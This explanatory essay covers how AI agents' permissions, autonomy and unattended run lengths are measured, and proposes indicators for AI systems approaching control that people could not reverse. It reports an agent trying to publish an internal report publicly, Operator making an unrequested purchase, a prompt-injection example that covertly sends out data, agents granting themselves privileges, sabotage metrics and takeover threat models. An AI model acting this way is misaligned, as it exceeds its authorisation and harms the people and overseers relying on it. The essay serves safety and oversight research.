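# Tracking how the permissions and autonomy given to AI agents grow over time

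## What permissions and autonomy mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model, today almost always a large language model, with tools that let it take actions such as running code, sending messages or paying for things. A chatbot without tools can only write text, which a person has to act on before anything else changes. Since 2024 people have given agents more tools and more accounts, let them run longer unattended and left more decisions to them. AI companies, government institutes and academics have started to measure this growth, using data such as usage logs and payment records. Their numbers are easy to misread for a reader who doesn't know what an agent does at each step and where a person can stop it.

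### One task under three settings

The language model inside an agent writes requests to use tools, and an ordinary program carries them out, so the model never accesses files directly. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model the user's instruction and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a tool request, such as a command to run. The program executes any request, adds the output to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model, repeating this until the model replies without a tool request. Bolin calls the whole process from instruction to final message a turn. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls and can end with either a result or a question to the user.

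Because the program executes the requests, it can also check them first, and an approval system does its work in that gap.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, gives developers a small example. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", a file of login code. The agent runs the project's tests (short programs that check whether the code works correctly), and three fail. It reads auth.ts and the matching test file, edits auth.ts, and runs the tests again. All three now pass, and the agent reports that it has fixed the bug.

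The settings determine how often a person has to approve an agent's actions during a task. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes, which users can adjust with their own rules. The three arrangements below show the range, and the middle column assumes a list that contains only the test command.

| Step | Ask before each step | Allow listed actions | Approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
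| Run the tests | Person approves | Runs | Runs |
| Read the two files | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit auth.ts | Person approves | Person approves | Runs |
| Run the tests again | Person approves | Runs | Runs |

The finished change can be identical in all three columns, but the program stopped and waited for a person three times in the first, once in the second, and never in the third. The third column shows a form of auto-approve, which is any setting that lets the agent act without asking a person to confirm each step. Anthropic recommends automatically approving every action only inside isolated containers and virtual machines, where a mistake stays contained. Rules that forbid a particular action still apply there.

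A list of allowed actions often permits more than it appears to. A rule for `npm test` allows one command, but a rule for `npm *` allows every command that starts with npm, including those that download strangers' code or publish packages to the public. A rule that allows any Python command allows almost everything, since Python can start any other program. Refusals also restrict an agent less than they appear to, because they block one action but leave the goal in place. When a person or a rule turns down a request, the model receives a rejection message as the tool's output, and typically it then tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

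In 2026 Anthropic moved most users to a fourth arrangement, auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews requests in the person's place and blocks the risky ones. When auto mode was introduced in March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described the existing default, which asked for approval before every file write and shell command, as deliberately conservative. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the switch for individual and team subscriptions from 14 August, and by November auto mode was Anthropic's default for interactive coding sessions on every plan. The company argues that people approve nearly every prompt out of habit and that the classifier catches more. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier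 blocked it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the person takes over the decisions again.

In February 2026, users had to deliberately set up a Claude Code session to run without human approvals. Since August, most subscribers have had such sessions by default, so a rise in their share across that date is weak evidence of growing trust.

In a blog post with the same title as the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour. He is less sure that a classifier can stop every harmful action. In his example, a third-party package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before running the tests. The request looks routine, but the program that fetches the files secretly sends out private data. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could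 do harm.

### What an agent can reach

Permission is what an agent is allowed and technically able to do, including the accounts, systems and actions open to it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* treats this separately from when the agent must ask for approval. The operating system enforces Codex's sandbox, which by default lets commands write only inside the project folder and blocks network access. A separate approval policy sets when Codex must stop and ask. A user can set Codex never to ask and also restrict it to reading, so that it works without supervision but cannot edit files.

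To get into a system, an agent often needs credentials, such as a password or an access key, as well as tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of ChatGPT and a person's Google Drive. ChatGPT can get at the files through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser tool plus the person's login, or through a tool for running code plus an access token, so removing one route leaves the other two. Coding agents that run in a terminal can have even more access. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can run any command its user could. If a developer's laptop holds working keys to a live customer database, the agent can reach that database too, perhaps without the developer having thought about it. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so the user can undo the edit, but it has no such copy for changes to remote databases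 or deployed services.

Agents usually get further tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents in the standard's format, so one calendar tool can work with agents from several companies. Anyone can publish a server, and Stein's catalogue includes servers from AI developers, software firms such as Asana, a bank, and volunteers. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub on 5 December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built calendar tools into their own products. Bolin notes that an MCP server can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation. Codex's sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool, so MCP tools have to enforce their own limits.

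An agent's action space is the set of actions its tools make possible. Stein divides tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Tools of each kind can also be narrow or general, and general action tools widen the action space most. A tool that sends cryptocurrency through a single exchange is narrow, however much money it moves, while a tool that controls the mouse is general, because the agent can use it to attempt nearly anything a person could do at that screen.

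### Four properties that people run together

Capability is what the model could do, permissions are the tools and access it has been given, and autonomy is how far the agent works without human direction or approval in a given deployment. Stein adds goal complexity, the ability to pursue a high-level objective by breaking it into parts and revising the plan over a long period. For example, a research agent on a 2026 model can continue a project across many sessions, while a customer-service agent on an older model handles one simple request and keeps no memory of it. Goal complexity overlaps with capability, but it also depends on the memory system that developers build around the model.

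An agent can have few permissions and still be highly autonomous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) compares an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background unwatched with one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for advice. The first agent has more autonomy even though the second has more power to act, which the paper calls "agency". Autonomy also differs from capability, since a developer can make a very able model ask before every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found signs of a deployment overhang, meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them.

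All four grew between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer through its screen in 2024, and MCP came out that November. OpenAI launched the Codex command-line agent in April 2025. By early 2026 developers were running groups of agents that worked for hours. A year earlier, even the most sophisticated products had mostly followed a single conversation. Agents then spread from programming to general office work, with tools that send email and manage a company's shared documents. In October 2026 Anthropic began extending auto mode from Claude Code to most of its apps.

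### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade autonomy by the role left to the user. They hold the model, tools and request constant and vary only the design. In their running example, the user wants a research report on generative AI use in the United States.

1. The user is an operator. The user plans the work and does the browsing, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a page at the click of a button and completes lines of code.
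2. The user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the user rewrites it directly, handing over the reading and keeping the data analysis. Either can work alone for a while, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. The user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work, and asks which strands of the literature deserve more attention. The user can comment and request changes but may have no way to take over.
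4. The user is an approver. The agent comes back only when something blocks it or when an action needs sign-off. It asks for a password at a login page. It picks a bullet-point format for the report and asks for a yes or no, where a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report.
5. The user is an observer. The agent delivers the whole report, having worked around every obstacle by itself. The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

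The scale is more useful for designing agents than for tracking how their autonomy grows. Claude Code is at level 4, where the user is an "approver", when it asks before every edit, although such a user checks far more than that word suggests. With all prompts off, it still falls short of level 5 because the user can interrupt and redirect it. Replacing the human approver with a classifier, probably the largest change of 2026 in how people supervise coding agents, barely affects an agent's rating. Feng, McDonald and Zhang also let the "user" be another AI, so an agent that consults a second agent at every step is rated low in autonomy even if no human ever checks its work. A measure of human control should count only human involvement.

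One proposed framework would measure an agent's level of autonomy by experiment. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least help the agent needs to reach that rate determines its level. But an agent can fail the first round because the model is not good enough or because its designers made it wait for an answer, so the result mixes capability with autonomy, which the framework was meant to separate.

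### Why growth in access matters

The everyday reason to track permissions is that access lets an agent's faults cause damage. An agent with only reasoning tools can mislead its user, as Stein points out, but it cannot act on the error itself. Many agents also run on the same few models, so a flaw in one model appears in every agent built on it.

An agent's good behaviour so far may not show how it would behave with more permissions. An agent that would never seize control from people and one that would do so if it were confident of success could both maintain a website well, because the second would have nothing to gain by misbehaving and a good chance of getting caught. Seeing the job done well wouldn't help tell which kind of agent was doing it, since evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that they predict it differently. *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*,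 by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), compares the agent's choice to that of an employee who considers stealing from the company's payment system. The employee's choice depends on their scruples, the chance of success, the size of the prize, the consequences of failure and how good the honest job is. Giving an agent new permissions changes several of these factors at once.

How far restraint carries over therefore depends on how far the agent's present powers are from a decisive opportunity, meaning a situation in which an AI system, or many copies of it, could take control that people could not later reverse. An agent with full rights over one company's customer database could delete it, and the company might never recover, but its staff could still revoke the agent's credentials and switch it off. Now suppose that copies of one model administer most large data centres, including those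 they run on, along with the shutdown accounts, the monitoring, and enough of the power and communications networks that people could not easily cut them off. This is a decisive opportunity, because if those copies acted together, people might have no working way to take the access back. Nick Bostrom's older term, "decisive strategic advantage", means a lead large enough for complete world domination, and the classic discussion is about one superintelligent system holding it. Carlsmith argues that exposure to many AI systems at once, none of them dominant alone, will be much harder to avoid.

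Good conduct with small powers is still useful evidence. An agent that takes unauthorised access whenever it can will probably do so early, when there is little to gain. Carlsmith's later essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* notes that we can be quite confident a best friend would not commit murder given the chance, even if the friend has never had the chance. But people know far less about what drives an AI model than about what drives a friend, and if a model failed the test when it had a real decisive opportunity, there would be no second attempt. A year of good conduct with one live database is decent evidence of how an agent would behave with a second database, but weak evidence of how it would behave with the data centres. Judging the size of the next step requires records of what agents can access and of which indicators would show them getting closer to a decisive opportunity.

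## Which measurements would show decisive opportunities coming closer

Even a perfect record of agents' access doesn't show which permissions matter. Most new permissions have no bearing on control. An agent that can now book meeting rooms, for example, is more useful but hardly more dangerous. Identifying the permissions that do matter requires a theory of how AI systems could gain control that people could not take back. Some accounts have AI systems seizing control when they get the chance, while others have people handing it over in small pieces, and the two kinds of account call for partly different measurements.

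### What an AI system would need

Carlsmith's early report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) loosely defines power as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, such as money, computing capacity and social influence. The report adds that the tasks that confer power can change as society and technology change, so any list of dangerous permissions will go out of date. For example, administrator rights over a hospital's AI agents gave no one power before hospitals had agents, so an older list would omit them.

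Carlsmith's 2025 essay comparing an AI agent to a thieving employee comes closer to something measurable. It defines a dangerous rogue option as a course of action that would give an AI system power nobody intended it to have, with a more than trivial chance of success. A vulnerability condition begins when AI systems would have such options unless people actively removed them. From then on, safety depends on people's restrictions, the systems' motives, or both. If a company knows that its model could break through security and copy itself elsewhere, and relies on the model not wanting to, safety depends only on the model's motives. The condition is global when humanity's control is at stake.

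Carlsmith also distinguishes cases by how many AI systems it would take to seize a decisive opportunity. If one system could do it alone, the danger would show up in the largest permissions that any single agent holds. If several systems worked together, each could have modest permissions, and the danger would show up only when someone added them up. Systems can also go rogue separately. For example, company A's model might go rogue, and company B's model, which people turn to for help, might then go rogue for its own reasons. This is worse if the two failures happen close together, because people have less time to deal with the first, so we also need to measure how quickly people respond.

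Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has the most practical version for someone holding access records. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, set aside the question of which capabilities make a model dangerous, because researchers agree neither on the capabilities nor on the thresholds. They look at three things that people outside the model can control:

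- The deployment context is the use together with the setting. A system that transliterates archive documents for an army and one that helps to choose targets share a setting, but only the second is high-stakes.
- Affordances are the means of acting that a system has, such as internet access or a cloud account.
- Permissions, in their narrow sense, are authorisations to use those means. An agent may be able to open a social media site and read it, yet have no authorisation to post.

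Permission in the wider sense includes both affordances and these narrow permissions. Stix and colleagues recommend the old security principle of least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires, but they doubt that the principle will hold for long. As models improve, they expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could acquire, enough access and capability to cause a catastrophe if something goes wrong, such as misaligned goals or a malfunction.

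They argue that a catastrophe would then be very hard to avoid, since nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction. This seems too strong. Their example of a plain malfunction is an early GPT model that explained the word "distribute" when asked about a rare string of characters, and that fault seems unlikely to end in disaster. Catastrophe also doesn't become likely just because some risk remains each year. A constant 1 percent chance each year adds up to 63 percent over a century, but if the chance starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total never reaches 2 percent. The risk depends on whether safeguards improve faster than access grows, which we can only find out by measuring both.

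Records of access are a better place to start tracking the danger than counts of accidents, although accidents would be easier to track. A shop's agent can make many bad purchases without getting any closer to controlling a power grid. Stix and colleagues call small failures "deviations", and cite the time OpenAI's Operator agent bought an item after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They leave open which deviations, if any, are warning signs of something larger.

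### Control lost through small delegations

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without a hostile AI, a seizure of power by AI, or a sudden leap in capability. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI systems take over that work, ordinary incentives could wear away human influence.

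Suppose a bank lets an agent approve small loans. The agent does well, so the bank raises its limit every year and stops replacing credit officers who retire. Each step is sensible, and the bank could reverse any one of them. After ten years, the bank still has the legal right to take back lending decisions, but nobody on its staff knows how to make them.

Whether the bank could still lend with the agent switched off is a better test of this change than the agent's loan limit, which would show only part of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. A drill in which staff run the service for a day without agents would reveal more than a list of the agents' permissions.

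Gradual accounts also have weaknesses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption. They can also define "loss of control" too broadly to be informative. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as setting goals and achieving them, and concludes that the potential for losing it to AI has existed for a long time. An indicator built on that definition would have been rising for years, so a further rise would be poor evidence that a decisive opportunity was near.

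### Seven indicators

These accounts suggest seven quantities to track. None measures a decisive opportunity directly, and a rise in only one may be harmless. It would be worrying if several rose together for agents that run on the same model.

| Indicator | What to count | A rise that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Largest unapproved sum | The most money one agent can move, per payment and per day, before a person has to agree | From sums the owner could absorb to sums that could rent enough computers to run many copies of the model elsewhere |
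| Administrator rights over critical systems | Agents that can change settings, users or backups in systems such as power, communications, finance, defence or AI research | From one organisation's system to systems that many others depend on, or to the agents' own shutdown controls |
| Longest run without review | Hours and actions between one human check and the next | Runs long enough to complete a harmful plan before anyone looks |
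| Power to grant access | Agents that can issue credentials or widen permissions, their own or other agents' | Any shift from requesting access to granting it without a person's consent |
| Copies of one model with such rights | Credentials carrying any of the rights above, grouped by the model behind them | One model holding most of the rights in a sector |
| Time to notice and halt | Minutes from a harmful action to its discovery, and from discovery until the last agent stops | Longer than the agents would need to do lasting damage |
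| Share of irreversible actions | Actions that people cannot undo, as a share of all actions and as a total, sorted by possible harm | From sent emails to deleted backups, large transfers or changes to physical equipment |

Spending limits can make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is. An agent with a limit of 50 dollars per payment and no daily limit can move any amount, given time. An agent that can edit the payroll file can move money without a payment tool. But an agent that may pay a million dollars to three named suppliers could be safer than one that may pay a thousand to anybody.

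Governments disagree about which systems are critical, so two countries' counts of administrator rights over those systems may not be comparable. Stix and colleagues note that the European Union's cybersecurity directive includes space, while the American list leaves out some of the European sectors and adds others, such as dams and nuclear reactors. They would add AI research, because AI systems that speed up the development of their successors could cause capabilities to grow very fast.

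If the number of agent sessions grows tenfold, the longest run will probably get longer even if typical use stays the same, so it helps to report a high percentile alongside the maximum. Run length in hours can also mislead, because an agent may spend most of a long run waiting for a program to finish.

Spot checks nominally shorten the time between reviews, but Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, warns that they work badly when a harmful plan takes few steps. If reviewers check a random tenth of an agent's actions, a plan that takes five actions has a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of escaping every check. Checking half the actions cuts that to about 3 percent but requires five times as many checks. Even then, a check helps only if the reviewer can recognise the problem.

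The power to grant access deserves particular attention because the limits recorded in the other six numbers are only provisional if an agent can widen its own permissions. Stix and colleagues give the example of an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials, and so can allocate itself resources or raise its own privileges. A permission list may miss such agents, since one with a terminal and an administrator's key can issue credentials even if nobody recorded that it could. The count can also overstate the problem, because an agent that starts helper agents grants no new access if the helpers get only the access it already had.

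Carlsmith treats each running copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, as a separate AI. But one copy on a company's servers can serve many customers at once, so it is better to count credentials. Grouping credentials by exact model version would still understate the danger. Carlsmith expects some similarity in motives to persist between differently fine-tuned versions, between generations, and even between models that different companies train in similar ways.

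A halt time means little without the agent's speed, because an agent that makes ten changes a minute will have made 200 by the end of a twenty-minute halt. An agent could also concentrate its harmful actions in a few minutes. Drills tend to understate halt times, because the staff already know that something is wrong and don't have to notice it, which may be the slowest part. A halt time that an AI laboratory measures on its own computers doesn't apply to copies of the agent running on somebody else's.

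The share of irreversible actions can fall simply because agents read more files, so the total number matters too. Whether an action is reversible also depends on what else the agent can access. A company can recover from a deleted database if the backups survive, but it may not recover if the same agent can delete the backups too.

### Ten thousand small permissions or one large one

Someone adding up permissions has to decide whether many small ones equal one large one. Suppose that in one case 10,000 agents can each spend $100 without approval, and in another a single agent can spend $1 million. The totals are equal. If each agent has a 1 percent chance per year of misusing everything it can spend, the average loss is also equal, at $10,000 a year.

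If the 10,000 agents fail independently, about 100 of them go wrong each year, and in 19 years out of 20 the total loss is between roughly 8,000 and 12,000 dollars, which an insurer would be happy to cover. The single agent usually loses nothing, but once in a hundred years, on average, it loses the full million.

If all 10,000 agents instead run on one model and act exactly alike, whatever makes one misuse its money makes them all do so. The owners together then face the same 1 percent chance of losing a million dollars, and the caps on individual agents no longer limit the worst case.

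Real agents would fall somewhere between these extremes, since they have different instructions and see different data. A standard formula gives the spread of the yearly loss around its average:

$$\sigma = s\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

Here *s* is the sum each agent can spend, *n* is the number of agents, *p* is an agent's yearly chance of failure, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' failures. *ρ* ranges from 0, when agents fail independently, to 1, when they all fail together or not at all.

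| Correlation | Spread of the yearly loss (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 dollars |
| 0.01 | 10,000 dollars |
| 0.1 | 31,500 dollars |
| 1 | 99,500 dollars, the same as for the single agent |

In the second row, a correlation of 0.01 makes the spread ten times as wide, because with so many agents, a slight tendency to fail together adds more to the spread than all the independent variation. A correlation that small would be almost impossible to detect by watching a few agents, so a year in which the failures looked unrelated would offer little reassurance.

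Agents that act alike are not necessarily working together. If taking control required one payment of 500,000 dollars, the single agent could make it, but at least 5,000 small agents would have to pool their money. Thousands of transfers into one account might well alert a bank. Carlsmith points out that copies of a model don't necessarily share long-term goals, because each might want power for itself. But they might coordinate without exchanging messages if each could predict what the others would do.

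The owner of the single agent can stop it by canceling one credential. The developer of a hosted model may be able to stop 10,000 agents running on it at once, but only by cutting off every customer who relies on them. If the model's weights are free to download, nobody can shut down all the agents centrally. A useful record would therefore give both the largest permission per agent and the total per model, since either number alone would leave out one of the two dangers.

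### Ways of collecting the data

One method that takes few resources is to read an agent's code without running it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for connecting language models to tools and to each other. Three researchers read each application's orchestration code, the ordinary software that passes the model's requests to its tools, and scored its autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions available, the environment, how freely agents interact, when a human can give input, and how well people can observe what is happening.

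Eight of the ten applications could run arbitrary code, seven had access to both the internet and the machine they ran on, and seven included agents that never consulted the user. Five combined all three. A survey like this could cover thousands of public projects and show whether that combination is spreading.

The scores were least reliable for the actions an agent can take, which matter most for tracking permissions. The researchers measured agreement between raters with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for these actions, partly because developers add their own tools outside the framework. Some applications were also platforms on which each user sets the agent's autonomy. Raters normally can't tell from source code whose password the agent will receive, how large its budget will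 be, or how many copies will run. Outsiders can't score closed products this way at all.

Records from agents in use would fill some of those gaps. Alan Chan and colleagues assess agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). An identifier lets the other party to an interaction see whether an AI agent is involved and which one. It would apply when the agent uses outside tools and services, whereas a watermark marks only the text, images or audio that a model produces. If identifiers also named the underlying model, a bank could count how many of its payment requests came from the same model. Logs would show how long runs last and how many irreversible actions agents take, and monitoring could shorten the time it takes to notice problems.

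The same records could reveal a lot about the people using the agents, and would give power to whoever held them. Chan and colleagues discuss both problems. Agents can document their activities far more fully than human employees do, but *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that they work too fast and at too large a scale for ordinary monitoring to follow. An agent that had escaped its owner's control would also have little reason to keep its identifier on.

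AI companies' own research is a natural place to begin, because a company's agents may work there on the next generation of agents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics. The closest to the indicators above is a permission list, in which the company records how much human review it requires for each important action, such as changing live code, starting a training run or deploying a model. Companies have to make these decisions anyway, so writing them down should be fairly easy. But practice may differ from the list, for example if companies grant exceptions freely or reviewers approve actions at a glance.

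Three other metrics in the set would help to catch that. One tracks how long defects in AI-made work go undiscovered, sorted by severity and by the kind of review the work received. Another counts incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert real research, and a third measures how often a company's oversight catches a system that testers have told to attempt sabotage. A rise in recorded incidents could mean worse behaviour or better detection. The sabotage tests help to separate the two, although a system following testers' orders may behave differently from one that attempts sabotage for its own reasons.

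Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of some metrics, including the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and subversion incidents. They don't suggest including permission lists, which is a pity because these would take little effort to provide. They acknowledge that many of their metrics lag behind events, and that there may be little room left to act by the time one looks alarming. Companies could also understate their automation to avoid regulation.

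No one has settled what number should trigger action, either. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has reported metrics on AI's role in its development work and on the company's ability to oversee agents and intervene in what they do, but has not proposed levels at which these metrics would trigger limits. A company that sets its threshold after seeing the current number will be tempted to set it slightly above that number.

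### Whether people would hand over decisive powers at all

Tracking agents' permissions could be misplaced effort if people keep the decisive powers for themselves. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect roughly that in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". They separate capability from power, and in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they predict that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, which gives companies, institutions and governments many chances to intervene. They argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so a model can't remove them by improving its own design.

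Their argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down, so the rapid advances of 2026 do not refute it. If they are right, models should keep improving while administrator rights over critical systems and authority to spend large sums without approval stay rare. A rise in high-stakes permissions alongside capability would be evidence against their prediction. They also describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction, and say that the limits *should* stay outside the systems. People who want to follow that advice need to track permissions to know whether they are doing so.

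Critics first reply that competition will push permissions up. Stix and colleagues expect economic and military rivals to accept more risk to match each other's speed. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that the builders of the most powerful AI systems publicly call the pace too fast, yet say that none of them could slow down alone. The pressure should be greatest where a few seconds decide the outcome, as in cyber defence. It is weaker elsewhere. Banks, for example, have long required a second signature on large payments because the occasional disaster is worse than the delay.

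Convenience can lead people to give up control even without pressure from a rival, as with the coding-agent users who approved prompts out of habit. *Who Can Say No?* argues that people give control away more than AI takes it, and mentions agents still following instructions from people who have long since moved on to other things. But a developer who approves edits to a test file with little scrutiny risks little when the project is under version control, so this habit is weak evidence that the operators of a power station will be as relaxed.

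The strongest reply to the objection is that an AI system might gain more access than it was granted, by exploiting a security flaw, finding a forgotten credential, or persuading a badly informed employee. Withholding permissions does not protect against a system that can get them anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that AI can be controlled without first aligning its goals, and that this doesn't require scientific breakthroughs. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls this claim "deeply wrong". Experiments can test part of this dispute by giving agents restricted access and seeing whether they stay within it. Permission lists are no help here because they contain only the access somebody decided to grant, and an agent's effective access, meaning everything it can reach, may be much larger.

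## How long agents run unattended and how people supervise them

The longest run without review has the most published data of the seven indicators, because companies that host coding agents log when each run starts and stops. Nearly all of the data comes from programming, where people adopted agents first and can test a result before using it. The logs provide better information about how long agents ran than about what people did in the meantime. For example, a developer may follow a forty-minute run line by line and never look at a two-minute one.

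### Run lengths in Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, uses records from Claude Code and from the company's public API, through which customers build Claude into their own software. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end because Claude Code is its own product. The API records cover thousands of different deployments, but only as separate tool calls that Anthropic can't reliably join into sessions. All the study's run lengths therefore come from Claude Code.

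A turn lasts from when Claude begins work on an instruction until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Almost every percentile below the 99th was just as stable. But the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

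From mid-January it fell somewhat, to about 42 minutes. Anthropic offers two guesses as to why: the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of sessions, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

Turn length can also change for reasons unrelated to autonomy. Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates text 2.5 times as quickly, so a 45-minute run spent entirely on generating text would shrink to 18 minutes with no more supervision than before. Subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts and directs, can also shorten turns. Four working in parallel can do an hour's work in a 15-minute turn.

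Researchers reading logs can also mistake an agent's messages for a person's. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) points out that when one agent starts another session and gives it instructions, those messages may look exactly like typed ones. Each such message would end one turn and begin another, so a long unattended run could look like a series of short, supervised ones. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, checked 100 messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes, so the problem was probably small in early 2026. It will grow if agents take over more of the work of directing other agents.

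### How a flat percentile can hide more long runs

Suppose people start a million turns in a week and 1,000 of them last longer than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. Later, newcomers add another million turns, most of them short, while the original users become more willing to let the agent run.

| Group | Turns per week | Longer than 45 minutes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original users, before | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.10% |
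| Original users, after | 1,000,000 | 1,800 | 0.18% |
| Newcomers | 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.02% |
| Everyone, after | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.10% |

The percentile is still 45 minutes, although the number of long runs has doubled and the original users start them 80 percent more often. If the original users had not changed, there would be 1,200 long runs among two million turns, or 0.06 percent, and the percentile would have fallen even though there were more long runs than before.

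The number of long runs probably grew in early 2026 even though the percentile fell from 45 minutes in early January to 42 minutes in mid-February. If turns doubled along with users, about twice as many turns ran past 42 minutes in mid-February as had run past 45 minutes in early January. Use has kept spreading since then. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic notes that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

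A percentile of run length describes the typical or the extreme user. Assessing the risk that agents finish harmful plans before anyone looks requires the number of runs over a fixed length, preferably split by when each user joined.

### Later measurements

Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, collected Claude Code records from its client companies in spring 2026. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports a median run time of one minute and a 99th percentile of 27 minutes. The 99.9th percentile is 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's January figure.

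Part of that difference comes from the way Jellyfish counts. It works in whole minutes and adds one to each turn, so no turn can be shorter than a minute, and a median of one minute means only that at least half of the turns were about that short. Its count also includes idle time. In a small sample of the longest runs, the analysts found one agent that spent over three hours waiting for an automated build-and-test process and another that ran a check every ten minutes and produced no output. The longest turns averaged 0.4 commits (saved changes to the code), so at least six in ten ended without one.

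*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a much larger data set of 13.5 million US sessions with the agent in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, from the first week of June 2026. The median turn took 63 seconds and the 90th percentile was 392 seconds, but the mean was 396 seconds. A mean above the 90th percentile is a sign of a very heavy tail, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of how heavy.

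Half of the turns took at most 63 seconds, the next quarter at most 163, and the next 15 percent at most 392. Even if every one of these turns took the longest time possible for its group, together they would contribute only about 131 seconds to the mean of 396. The other 265 seconds must come from the longest tenth of turns, which therefore averaged at least 44 minutes and made up at least two-thirds of the agent's total running time. Some of that time may have been spent waiting, for example if the clock keeps running until somebody approves a command.

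Liu and colleagues also found that there were fewer sessions on weekends, but these averaged roughly 27 to 33 model calls each, compared with 22 to 28 on weekdays. This fits Anthropic's guess that people let agents do more on hobby projects than at work.

SWE-chat is the only one of these data sets that outsiders can inspect. Researchers at Stanford built it from public code projects whose developers had installed a tool that records agent sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes almost 18,000 sessions by 589 people up to September 2026. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. The median barely changed over the period, while the 99.9th percentile rose and fell. The developers were early adopters of the recording tool, and 16 percent of the sessions came from the company that makes it. If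 a developer abandoned an agent's work entirely, the session is usually missing from the data set.

| Source | Records | Median turn | Long turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code, autumn 2025 to early 2026 | 45 seconds | 99.9th percentile: from under 25 to over 45 minutes, then about 42 |
| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code at client companies, spring 2026 | 1 minute (the lowest possible value) | 99.9th percentile: 94 minutes |
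| Liu and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, June 2026 | 63 seconds | 90th percentile: 6.5 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code on public projects, January to September 2026 | 20 seconds | 99.9th percentile: 55 minutes |

The rows can't be read as a trend because the products, users and definitions all differ. In every row, though, the typical turn lasts about a minute or less. One reason is that many turns are just conversation. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study OpenAI ran on its own usage data, reports that only 60.3 percent of Codex turns in the week before 11 June 2026 used any external tool. Turns in which the agent only answers a question pull the median down, so it is a poor guide to how long agents act alone.

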